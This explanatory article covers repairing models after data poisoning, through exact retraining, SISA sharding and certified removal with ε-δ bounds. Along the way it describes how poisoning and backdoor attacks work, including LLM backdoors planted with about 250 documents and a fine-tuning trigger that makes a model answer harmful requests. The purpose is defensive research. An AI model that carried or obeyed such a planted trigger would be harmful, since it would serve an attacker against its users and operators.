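# Certified data removal and causal unlearning: removing the influence of poisoned training data

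## How poisoned data changes a model, and what repair requires

Certified data removal and causal unlearning are two methods for repairing a machine-learning model after an attacker has tampered with its training data. This tampering is called data poisoning, and a training example that the attacker planted or altered is a poisoned sample. Both methods belong to machine unlearning, the study of how to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. Causal unlearning dates from 2018 and certified removal from 2019–2020. The same problem has since arisen in generative models, which produce text, images or other content.

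Few attacks have been documented outside the laboratory, because an attacker needs some control over what goes into training. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology describes several in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025). In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to corrupt its spam filter.

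### From samples to parameters

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, its parameters, and training is the search for good values. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, give the standard account for a classifier. The training set holds $S$ inputs $x_i$ with labels $z_i$, and the algorithm looks for the parameters $\Theta$ that make the total loss smallest:

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i\right)$$

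The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the model's prediction $F_\Theta(x_i)$ lies from the label. Training a neural network reduces this loss in many small steps. At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of samples, computes the gradient (the direction in which the loss on that batch increases fastest) and shifts the parameters in the opposite direction. One sample can shift every parameter in the network, and each later step starts from the parameters left by the previous one.

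A spam filter shows the same thing with simpler arithmetic. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter that learns by counting words. For each word $w$ it computes a raw spam score

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s_w}{s_w + h_w}$$

where $s_w$ is the fraction of the spam emails in the training set that contain the word, and $h_w$ is the same fraction for the legitimate emails. The filter smooths these scores and combines the most telling ones into a score for the whole message. Above 0.9 the message is spam, up to 0.15 it is legitimate, and anything between is "unsure".

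A word that occurs in 20 of 5,000 legitimate emails and in 1 of 5,000 spam emails has a raw score of about 0.05. Adding 101 spam emails that contain it raises the score to 0.83.

Deleting those 101 emails from the disk now does not change the filter, because it works from stored counts that still include them. A SpamBayes administrator who knows which emails to remove can subtract them from the counts. A deep network keeps no such record of each sample's contribution. Many samples shape each parameter, and every training step after the poisoned batch depends on it. Repair therefore has to address the data's effects on the trained model as well as the data itself, as *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) points out. Training a new model without the bad samples does this, but it is often prohibitively expensive for large models.

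### Four kinds of poisoning

The simplest attack is mislabelling, which changes the labels but not the samples themselves. Cao, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Repair of Polluted Machine Learning Systems via Causal Unlearning*, simulated an administrator who hires 1,000 crowdworkers to sort about 466,000 emails into spam and legitimate mail. Between 5% and 30% of the workers were malicious. Some flipped the label of every email they were given, while others flipped only one class, or only emails containing a word such as "laptop" or "schedule". The accuracy of the SpamBayes filter, about 92–93% on clean data, fell to between 15.2% and 51%, a much larger drop than the share of wrong labels would suggest.

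An attacker who can't control the labels can still write samples and get them into the training set. In the dictionary attack of Nelson and colleagues, the attacker sends spam filled with ordinary English words, in one version all 98,568 words of a dictionary. The victim correctly labels these emails as spam, and the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. After 101 such emails were added to a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it on. The 1% figure understates the attacker's effort because the emails are so long. At 2% of the messages, they contained about seven times as many words as the entire original dataset. Cao and colleagues reproduced this attack through a honeypot, a decoy mailbox that collects spam for training. Poisoned emails made up 0.5% to 4% of the training set, and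 accuracy fell from 94.8% to between 59.3% and 81.4%.

Targeted poisoning is quieter. The attacker wants the model to get one chosen test input wrong and everything else right. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, did this to a classifier of dogs and fish with a single added image. Suppose the target $t$ is a photo of a fish. The attacker takes a photo of a dog, $b$, and computes a poisoned image

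$$p = \arg\min_{x}\; \|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's internal representation of an image just before its last layer. The right-hand term keeps the image looking like the dog, so that an honest annotator labels it "dog". The left-hand term places it beside the fish in the internal representation. When the last layer learns to put the poisoned image among the dogs, the boundary between the classes turns and usually takes the fish along with it.

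The attack worked in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target. But the conditions favored the attacker, because only the last layer was trained, and its 2,048 weights were enough to fit all 1,801 training images, including the poison. When Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers, they needed about 50 poisoned images per target and succeeded at most 60% of the time. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) showed that networks trained from scratch on the large ImageNet collection are also vulnerable. They altered 0.1% of the training images, almost invisibly, so that the gradients of those images pointed in the same direction as the gradient that would train the network to misclassify the target. They give the example of a luggage scanner that passes one particular bag but works normally on all others.

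A backdoor is a behaviour that the model learns from poisoned samples and shows only when the input contains a trigger, such as a word, a phrase or an image pattern. Gu and colleagues pasted a small yellow square onto training images of stop signs and labelled them as speed-limit signs. They then photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck on it. The network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Unlike targeted poisoning, a backdoor lets the attacker choose the input later, but it also requires the attacker to put the trigger on that input.

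A very small amount of text can plant a backdoor in a language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included documents in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, while 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The planted behaviour can also be more specific than gibberish. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, used triggers made of three unusual words each. One trigger switched the model's output to French, and another made it write "MY NAME IS BOB".

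### Accuracy and attack success

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. With the yellow square as the trigger, it was 90.3%, and the network's average accuracy on clean images of traffic signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. With a picture of a flower as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 93.7% of stop signs, and clean accuracy was 90.2%. Both backdoored networks were about as accurate on clean images as the network without the backdoor, so an owner who tests only on clean images will accept either one.

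Targeted poisoning is also hard to detect from overall accuracy, which fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%, in the dog and fish experiments. The dictionary attack and wholesale mislabelling do show up in overall accuracy, because they degrade the model across the board. NIST classes such attacks as availability poisoning and notes that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal them.

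In their experiments with a trigger that switches a model from English to German, Souly and colleagues also tested phrases that resembled the trigger. The model mostly continued in English, so a tester who guesses close to the real trigger may still see nothing wrong. Continued training on clean text slowly lowered the attack success rate, at a pace that varied with how the poison had entered the training data.

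Any test of a repair needs to measure both accuracy and attack success rate. A model can stay accurate and still have its backdoor, and a clumsy repair that ruins the model will also bring the attack success rate close to zero.

### Finding, removing, checking

The owner of a poisoned model has to find the poisoned samples, remove their influence, and check that the influence is gone. Few methods cover all three steps.

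Poisoned samples are hard to find because training sets can hold millions of samples, too many to inspect by hand. Cao and colleagues observe that an attack leaves a causal chain, from poisoned samples to a damaged model to mistakes that users notice. Causal unlearning traces this chain backwards. Users report mistakes, an administrator confirms them, and a program called KARMA removes groups of samples from training and checks whether the mistakes disappear. KARMA's main contribution is this search, since it relies on existing unlearning techniques to delete the groups responsible from the model.

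Certified data removal begins after the search for poisoned samples. Given a list of samples to delete, the method adjusts the model's parameters and provides a proven limit on how well any test could distinguish the result from a model trained without those samples. It cannot detect poison, so if the list is wrong, it will remove the influence of harmless samples just as effectively.

Researchers can easily test whether unlearning has removed a backdoor because they planted the trigger and know what it is. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) poison a dataset, train a model on it, and measure the poison's effect before and after running the unlearning method. For a backdoor, they measure the attack success rate and compare the result with a model retrained without the poison. The owner of an attacked model usually doesn't know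 the trigger, so they can't compute this rate. They must either recover the trigger, perhaps from poisoned samples found by a search, or rely on a proof of removal instead of a test.

### What counts as removed

Write $D$ for the training set. The forget set $F$ contains the samples whose influence is to go, and the retain set $R = D \setminus F$ is everything else. Exact retraining means training a new model from scratch on $R$. If $A$ is the training algorithm and $U$ the unlearning procedure, exact unlearning requires, for every $D$ and every $F$, that

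$$U(A(D), F) \;\text{ and }\; A(D \setminus F)$$

have the same distribution. The definition speaks of distributions because training involves chance, in the starting values of the parameters and the order of the samples, so that two runs on identical data give different models. Approximate unlearning asks only that the altered model resemble the retrained one, and may or may not come with a proven bound on the difference. *Position* (2026), a paper critical of how loosely researchers apply the word "unlearning" to language models, describes the exact version as rarely attainable at large scale. It also allows two yardsticks for the approximate version: the distance between the models' parameters, or the distance between their behaviour.

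In both versions, the standard of comparison is the model that retraining would have produced, and that model may perform well on the forget set. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) points out that a retrained model can classify forgotten samples correctly because it generalises from the others. A retrained classifier will probably still recognise a deleted photo of a dog, but it should not predict "speed limit" for a stop sign that had been given that false label. High loss on the forget set is therefore the wrong general requirement, and it doesn't prove removal either, because a badly damaged model has high loss on everything.

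Much of the research on unlearning grew out of privacy law, such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people request deletion of their data. Unlearning for privacy aims to prevent anyone from detecting that a deleted sample was in the training set. Membership alone can be sensitive, for instance in a study of patients with a rare disease. The usual test is a membership inference attack, which in its simplest form guesses "member" whenever the model's loss on a sample falls below a threshold. After perfect unlearning, the attack flags deleted samples no more often than samples the model never saw.

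For security, the test is whether the harmful behaviour remains, and a method can pass one test and fail the other. Bouger and colleagues removed backdoors by further training the model on text in which ordinary sentences followed the trigger. This teaches the model to ignore the trigger, but it isn't designed to reproduce the model that retraining would have produced, and traces of the poisoned documents may well survive. Conversely, Pawelczyk and colleagues found that most of the methods they examined did well on a standard membership test even though the poisoned samples still had a measurable influence on the model.

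*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) identifies further differences between removing private data and removing poison. Deleting clean private data tends to make a model worse, whereas deleting poison should improve it on the inputs that the attack affected. Poisoned samples also don't need to be kept confidential, so a defender can keep them and use them to look for more. A person who asks for deletion specifies the data, so retraining on the retain set fully satisfies the request. After an attack, nobody tells the owner which samples are poisoned, and retraining removes only the poison that the owner has found and put in the forget set.

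## Exact retraining, its cost and its shortcuts

Exact retraining removes the forget set's influence because the training algorithm receives only the retain set and some random numbers. This holds for any type of model and any type of poison. Retraining removes even a backdoor whose trigger the owner has never discovered, as long as every poisoned sample is in the forget set.

The owner also has to start from parameters that the poison has not influenced. These can be random values or a checkpoint (a copy of the parameters saved partway through the old run), provided the checkpoint was saved before training reached the first poisoned sample. The owner must also remove data derived from the poison. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) uses the word "lineage" for the computations and derived data that result from a piece of raw data. If the poisoned model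 has written synthetic text for a later training set, that text is part of the poison's lineage, and training on it could bring the behaviour back.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning*, reject retraining as a gold standard for generative models because it is expensive, separate runs give different models, and a retrained model can still generalise to the deleted data. The cost is the most serious of these objections after an attack, when the other two don't matter much because none of the retrained models was trained on the poisoned data.

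### The price of a new run

A common rule of thumb puts the computation for training a language model at

$$C \approx 6\,N\,D$$

arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Computing the gradient takes about twice as much work again, which brings the total to six.

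The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned has 13 billion parameters and saw 260 billion tokens. Retraining it would take

$$6 \times (1.3\times10^{10}) \times (2.6\times10^{11}) \approx 2\times10^{22}$$

operations. Suppose that one processor sustains $4\times10^{14}$ operations per second. A thousand of them would finish in about 14 hours, which is affordable for a company.

Commercial models are far larger. Developers rarely publish their training compute, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, and many took considerably fewer. The figure includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. One commenter noted in reply that "most" leaves room for the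 largest models to exceed the figure. A run of $10^{26}$ operations is about 5,000 times the size of the 13-billion-parameter example. It would take the same thousand processors almost eight years, or 20,000 of them nearly five months.

The rule covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Pretraining once made up 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, but post-training can now use a significant amount too. Post-training started from the old parameters, so the owner has to repeat every stage of it on the new base model.

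Testing starts over as well, because the owner can't assume that the old results on safety and reliability apply to the new model.

During retraining, the owner must either keep the backdoored model in service or withdraw it and lose business. Cao and Yang treat this time as a period when the system remains vulnerable. If someone finds more poisoned samples after the new run, the owner must repeat the full retraining.

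### Subtracting a sample from sums

Some models allow a shortcut that is as exact as retraining. One example is SpamBayes, which stores word counts. Cao and Yang generalised the idea to any learning algorithm that uses the training data only through a fixed set of sums.

Before training, the algorithm fixes $m$ functions $g_1,\dots,g_m$, each of which turns a sample $x_i$ and its label $l_i$ into a number. It adds up each function over the training set,

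$$G_k = \sum_i g_k(x_i, l_i),$$

and computes the model from the totals alone: $\text{Learn}(G_1,\dots,G_m)$. The owner saves the totals along with the model. To forget a sample $x_p$, the owner subtracts its term from each total and computes the model again:

$$\text{Learn}\big(G_1 - g_1(x_p,l_p),\;\dots,\;G_m - g_m(x_p,l_p)\big)$$

Retraining without $x_p$ would produce exactly these totals, and therefore exactly this model. The subtraction takes $m$ steps regardless of the size of the training set, whereas retraining has to process every remaining sample.

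A naive Bayes spam filter fits this form. Its sums are counts, and each $g_k$ returns 1 for an email it counts and 0 otherwise. For example, suppose a filter is trained on ten unpoisoned emails, five spam and five legitimate. The word "meeting" occurs in three of the legitimate emails and one of the spam emails. An attacker then adds four more spam emails containing "meeting" to the training set.

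| Count | With the poison | Poisoned emails | After subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All emails | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| Spam emails | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Emails with "meeting" | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Spam emails with "meeting" | 5 | 4 | 1 |

For an email in which "meeting" is the only word the filter knows, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{spam}\mid\text{meeting}) = \frac{P(\text{spam})\;P(\text{meeting}\mid\text{spam})}{P(\text{meeting})}$$

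With the poison, this comes to $\frac{9}{14}\times\frac{5}{9}\div\frac{8}{14} = \frac{5}{8}$, and the filter calls the email spam. After the subtraction it comes to $\frac{5}{10}\times\frac{1}{5}\div\frac{4}{10} = \frac{1}{4}$, and the email gets through. All four counts have to change, including the total. (In their own example, Cao and Yang leave the total unreduced in the formula for $P(\text{spam})$, which looks like a misprint.)

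Poisoned data can also affect feature selection, which comes before the model. Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, first picks the features that best separate malicious programs from harmless ones, and an attacker can plant samples that make it pick the wrong ones. The selection test uses four counts per feature, so the owner can subtract the poisoned samples from those counts too, score the features again and then update the classifier. Cao and Yang added unlearning to an independent copy of Zozzle by changing 21 lines of code. In their test on a large set of real malware, retraining took 26 hours and unlearning took just under one second.

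How much time unlearning saves depends on the system. In LensKit, a program that recommends films and books, unlearning took 45 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for retraining. In a detector of malicious PDF files, unlearning and retraining took the same time because the training set held only 65 files. KARMA, the causal unlearning program, uses this kind of subtraction to test removals quickly.

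### Why gradient descent breaks the sums

At first sight, a neural network also learns from sums. If $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on sample $i$ with parameters $\theta$, and $\eta$ is the step size, one step of gradient descent on the full training set is

$$\theta_{j+1} = \theta_j - \eta \sum_i \nabla \ell_i(\theta_j)$$

Even an owner with enough storage to save the sum from every step could not avoid retraining, because each sum is valid only at the parameters where the algorithm computed it. Without one sample, the first step leads to slightly different parameters $\theta'_1$. The second step then needs the gradients of all the other samples at $\theta'_1$, but the stored sum holds their gradients at $\theta_1$. Every saved sum from the second step on is therefore out of date, and computing the right ones takes about as much work as retraining.

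For iterative algorithms, Cao and Yang propose subtracting the sample's contribution from the final state and resuming the algorithm from there until it converges again. The old state is usually close to the new solution, so this takes few iterations. The PDF detector needed 2.4 on average, compared with 42 for retraining. The detector is a support vector machine, a type of classifier with a single best solution, so both methods reach the same solution.

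Training a deep network can end at many different points, and the poison may have helped determine which one it reached. For algorithms with several possible end points, Cao and Yang's proof of completeness requires that the leftover state could also have been a starting state. A network starts from random values, which practically never amount to a trained model with a backdoor. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, add that when each step depends on earlier ones, the error of this approach has no bound unless the algorithm takes few steps, and deep networks take a great many.

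### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues limit how far each sample's influence can spread without changing the learning algorithm. Their method, SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated") training, randomly divides the training set into $S$ non-overlapping shards and trains a separate model on each. These models exchange no information, so a sample can affect only the model trained on its shard.

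The owner also divides each shard into $R$ slices. Each model trains on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, and the owner saves a checkpoint before adding each new slice. To classify an input, the system outputs the label that the most models predict. To delete a sample, the owner removes it from its slice, loads the last checkpoint from before that slice was added, and retrains only that shard's model from there. The result has the same distribution as a full SISA run on the retain set, so this is exact unlearning.

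With 20 shards, deleting one sample means retraining on at most a twentieth of the data. Slicing saves less, because the later stages go over more data than the early ones and the owner always has to repeat them. On average a single deletion costs a fraction

$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{1}{3R}$$

of retraining the shard, so slices alone can never speed it up by more than 1.5 times. Twenty shards of 50 slices each give an expected speed-up of about 30 for one deletion.

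The speed-ups were smaller in the experiments, which used the same 20 shards and 50 slices but deleted several samples at once. On a set of 250,000 shopping records, deleting eight samples was 4.63 times faster than full retraining. On about 600,000 images of house numbers, deleting 18 was 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases.

On ImageNet, sharding made deleting 39 samples only 1.36 times faster than full retraining, and top-five accuracy (the share of images whose correct label is among the model's top five guesses) fell by 19.45 percentage points. With 1,000 classes and 20 shards, each model trains on only about 64 images per class. Bourtoule and colleagues reduced this drop by starting every model from one shared, pretrained network and sharding only the data for the new task. In a test with ten shards, top-five accuracy then fell by less than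 one point. But retraining a shard can't remove the influence of poisoned data used to pretrain the shared network.

Bourtoule and colleagues set poisoning aside because, they argue, repairing it only requires restoring lost accuracy, not a guarantee as strict as theirs. That reasoning doesn't apply to backdoors, which barely reduce a model's accuracy. A strict guarantee would be valuable against backdoors, but SISA can provide one with little computation only for a handful of deletions.

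Suppose an attacker has scattered 250 poisoned samples at random over 20 shards. Each of them misses a given shard with probability 0.95, so the chance that all 250 miss it is

$$0.95^{250} \approx 0.0000027,$$

or about 3 in a million. Almost certainly, every shard contains poison and the owner has to retrain all 20 models. For $K$ deletions from a training set of $n$ samples, Bourtoule and colleagues give the expected number of samples to retrain on as

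$$n\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{S}\right)^{K}\right) - K$$

With a million training samples, 20 shards and 250 deletions, this is about 999,747. Full retraining would use 999,750. The saving disappears well before that point:

| Samples to delete | Expected share of the data to retrain on, 20 shards |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 8 | 34% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 60 | 95% |
| 250 | more than 99.9% |

Slices hardly help, because each shard holds about a dozen poisoned samples and the owner has to go back to the checkpoint before the earliest of them, which saves about 1% of the retraining work. Adding shards is not a practical fix either. The owner would need about 360 shards to leave half of them clean after 250 random deletions, and in the experiments accuracy fell by more than five points beyond 20 shards, even on easy tasks.

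Bourtoule and colleagues show that an owner who can predict which samples are likely to be deleted can reduce retraining by gathering them into a few small shards. This lowered accuracy by about one point in their test. An owner worried about poison could do the same with data from untrusted sources. For a language model, though, the untrusted source is the public web, which supplies much of the training text.

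### Exact methods for language models

SISA needs changes before it can work for text. Each of the 20 models would have to predict every token, and the system would have to combine their predictions, so running it would take about 20 times as much compute as running one model of the same size. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) calls such methods rarely practical for modern language models because they need special training pipelines and much more storage.

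Later work, which *SoK* (2026) reviews, looks for better ways to divide the data or retrains only adapters, small sets of extra parameters attached to a fixed model. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) trains the adapter layers one after another, each on a new slice of the fine-tuning data. To remove a sample, the owner switches off the layers that depend on its slice. This is exact and almost instant, but it covers only the fine-tuning data, and the owner would have to switch off most of the layers if the forget set were spread across many slices.

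*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) keeps a single model and makes its training repeatable. During the original run, the system logs the order of the samples, the random seeds and the learning rates, and saves checkpoints. To delete samples, it returns to the last checkpoint before any of them appeared and replays the rest of the run with their contribution set to zero. On a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, the replay matched every parameter of a separate run without the deleted samples, bit for bit.

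The method works only if the owner has kept the log from the start of training. It also saves little computation when the forget set is scattered. If 250 poisoned documents are spread at random through a training run, the first appears on average after 0.4% of the run, and the replay has to cover the other 99.6%.

### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues planted 250 documents in the training text. Before their experiments, researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of that text, and one earlier study used 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that share would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

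The researchers trained 72 models of four sizes, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents spread at random through the training text. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to make the best use of computing power, and some of the smaller models on half or twice that amount. To measure the attack, they compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and a rise of more than 50 indicates that the output is visibly gibberish. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

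The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, and their share of the training text made little difference. Larger models see more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but they also need fewer examples to learn. As models grow, retraining therefore takes more compute while the attack stays the same size. The table uses the $6ND$ rule to estimate that compute for the four model sizes. The attack in every row is the same 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens.

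| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of the tokens | Operations to retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | $4.3\times10^{19}$ |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | $4.8\times10^{20}$ |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | $5.9\times10^{21}$ |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | $2.0\times10^{22}$ |

Exact retraining takes about 470 times as much compute for the largest model as for the smallest, while the attacker's work stays the same. At 20 tokens per parameter, the training text grows in proportion to the model, so doubling the model's size quadruples the compute needed to retrain it. The attacker may even find it easier to get the poisoned documents into a larger training set, since larger sets draw on more places where an attacker can publish.

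This may not hold for larger models or more complex backdoors. The largest of these models took about 5,000 times less computation than a run of $10^{26}$ operations, and the backdoors were simple. Souly and colleagues also did not check whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives realistic post-training, and earlier findings conflict. Sharding might also hinder an attacker. Spread over 20 shards, 250 documents come to about 12 per model, far fewer than the 100 that failed to poison a model in the experiments. But the study did not test sharded training, and an attacker who knew about the shards could plant 20 times as many documents.

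Fine-tuning follows the same pattern. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available language model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned samples determined whether the attack succeeded, even when clean data rose from 1,000 to 100,000 samples. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

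Repair is much cheaper when the poison is only in the fine-tuning data, because an owner who has kept the model from before fine-tuning can repeat that short stage on the cleaned data. If the poison is in the pretraining text, there is no clean model to return to, and an owner who can't pay for a new pretraining run has to alter the trained parameters directly, usually with an approximate method.

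## What certified data removal guarantees

A model owner who alters trained parameters directly needs a standard for judging the result. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) define one, certified removal, in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*. They focus mainly on privacy requests but also mention poisoning as a reason to remove samples.

Like exact unlearning, certified removal compares two procedures: training on all the data and then removing a sample, and training without that sample from the start. Certified removal requires every kind of model to be about equally likely under either procedure, while exact unlearning requires the two distributions of models to be identical.

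### The definition

A removal mechanism $M$ performs ε-certified removal for a training algorithm $A$ if

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \;\le\; \frac{P\big(M(A(D), D, x) \in T\big)}{P\big(A(D \setminus x) \in T\big)} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}$$

for every training set $D$, every sample $x$ in it and every set of models $T$.

Here $A(D)$ is the model that the algorithm produces from the full training set, and $A(D \setminus x)$ is the model it produces without the sample $x$. The mechanism $M$ takes the trained model, the training set and the sample, and outputs a repaired model. $T$ can be any set of models, for example all those that classify a certain photograph as a stop sign. The numerator is the probability that the repaired model belongs to $T$, and the denominator is the same probability for the retrained model. ε (epsilon) controls how far the ratio can be from 1.

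At ε = 0.1 the ratio must lie between 0.90 and 1.11, and at ε = 1 between 0.37 and 2.72. If 100 of 10,000 retrained models belong to $T$, then at ε = 1 we should expect between 37 and 272 of 10,000 repaired models to belong to it. At ε = 0 the two distributions must be identical, as in exact unlearning.

A limit on the ratio is very strict about rare events. If retraining never produces a certain kind of model, the repair must never produce it either. Guo and colleagues therefore also define a relaxed version, (ε, δ)-certified removal, which adds a small allowance δ (delta):

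$$P\big(M(A(D), D, x) \in T\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(A(D \setminus x) \in T\big) + \delta$$

$$P\big(A(D \setminus x) \in T\big) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P\big(M(A(D), D, x) \in T\big) + \delta$$

They describe δ as an upper limit on the probability that the ratio bound fails. They use ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 in several of their experiments.

$T$ can also be the set of models for which a test returns yes, where the test inspects a model's parameters to determine whether the model ever saw $x$. If the test wrongly returns yes for 5% of retrained models, it returns yes for at most about 13.6% of repaired ones at these settings. The same limit applies to every possible test, including those not yet invented.

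### Why similar parameters are not enough

Guo and colleagues use a small linear regression to show that keeping the repaired parameters close to the retrained ones is not enough to guarantee removal. The training set has $d$ samples. Sample $i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros everywhere else, and its target value is $i$. The model has one weight per position, so only sample $i$ can affect weight $i$.

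If training starts with all weights at zero, or includes a penalty that pulls weights towards zero, weight 3 is exactly 0 when sample 3 is absent and nonzero when it is present. Suppose an approximate repair shrinks the weight from about 3 to 0.001. The repaired parameters are very close to the retrained ones, but anyone who looks at weight 3 can tell that sample 3 was in the training set. Let $T$ in the definition be the set of all models whose third weight is not zero. The repaired model is in $T$ with probability 1 and the retrained model with probability 0, so no finite ε satisfies the definition.

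Random noise can hide the leftover. Suppose both procedures add a random number to the weight, drawn so that the probability density of a value $b$ is proportional to $e^{-|b|/s}$. Shifting this distribution by 0.001 changes the density at any point by a factor of at most $e^{0.001/s}$, so ε is $0.001/s$. Noise with $s = 0.001$ gives ε = 1, and ten times as much noise gives ε = 0.1. A more accurate repair needs less noise for the same ε. Guo and colleagues apply the same principle to larger models and shrink the leftover with a Newton update, a single correction to all the parameters.

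An owner who cares only about behaviour could accept a weight of 0.001, because the model now predicts 0.001 where it used to predict about 3. Guo and colleagues call certified removal a very strong notion and say that weaker ones may be enough in practice. Certified removal is useful after an attack because it covers every behaviour, and the owner may not know which one the attacker planted.

### Comparison with differential privacy

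The definition borrows its form from differential privacy, a standard for algorithms that work on personal data. A training algorithm $A$ is ε-differentially private if, for every set of models $T$ and any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one sample,

$$e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P(A(D) \in T)}{P(A(D') \in T)} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

Differential privacy is sufficient for certified removal. Setting $D'$ to $D \setminus x$ in its definition gives certified removal with a removal mechanism that leaves the model unchanged, because no single sample had much influence on the model. But differential privacy also limits what a model can learn from any one sample, and Guo and colleagues note that most differentially private models lose a lot of accuracy, even at large ε.

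Certified removal does not require differential privacy. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, stores its training samples and gives each new input the label of the stored sample that most resembles it. Deleting a sample from the store produces a classifier identical to one built without that sample, so removal is trivial and ε is 0. Yet the classifier is not differentially private, because anyone who inspects the store can see whether the sample is there.

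Guo and colleagues place certified removal between retraining and private training. Retraining doesn't reduce accuracy, but each removal takes a great deal of computation. Private training reduces accuracy, but removals need no further computation. Certified removal makes removals fast, but the noise it adds reduces accuracy somewhat.

Differential privacy limits the influence of a poisoned sample even if nobody ever finds it. As *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) points out, it gives its guarantee in advance, for all datasets and all samples. The guarantee is weaker for a group of samples than for one. This effect is called group privacy, and *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) uses it to extend the guarantee from one deletion to many. If training is ε-differentially private for one sample, it is $k\varepsilon$-differentially private for $k$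 samples. To get ε = 1 against 250 poisoned documents, the owner would have to train with ε = 0.004 for each document, which would take far more noise.

### What the guarantee means for a backdoor

Let $T$ be the set of models that obey the trigger, for example all those with an attack success rate above 50%. Suppose a retrained model belongs to $T$ with probability $p$. If the certificate covers the whole forget set, then

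$$P(\text{repaired model obeys the trigger}) \le e^{\varepsilon} p + \delta$$

With ε = 1, δ = 0.0001 and $p$ = 1%, the limit is $2.718 \times 0.01 + 0.0001$, or about 2.7%. The owner doesn't need to know the trigger, because the inequality holds for every $T$ and so for every trigger.

The value of $p$ matters as much as ε. A model trained on clean data is very unlikely to write gibberish after an arbitrary phrase, so $p$ may be tiny for a backdoor that causes this. In targeted poisoning, $p$ can be much larger, since a clean model may also misclassify a difficult photograph. The table gives the limit for two values of $p$, with δ = 0.0001.

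| ε | Limit if $p$ = 1% | Limit if $p$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 20% | 0.2% |
| 5 | none | 1.5% |
| 10 | none | none |

"None" means the right-hand side exceeds 100%. Large values of ε occur in practice. Classical differential privacy results assume ε is below 1, but Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, say this is sometimes hard to achieve for deep networks. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, warn that companies could advertise deletion guarantees whose parameters make them almost worthless, and recommend including the parameters in any public claim.

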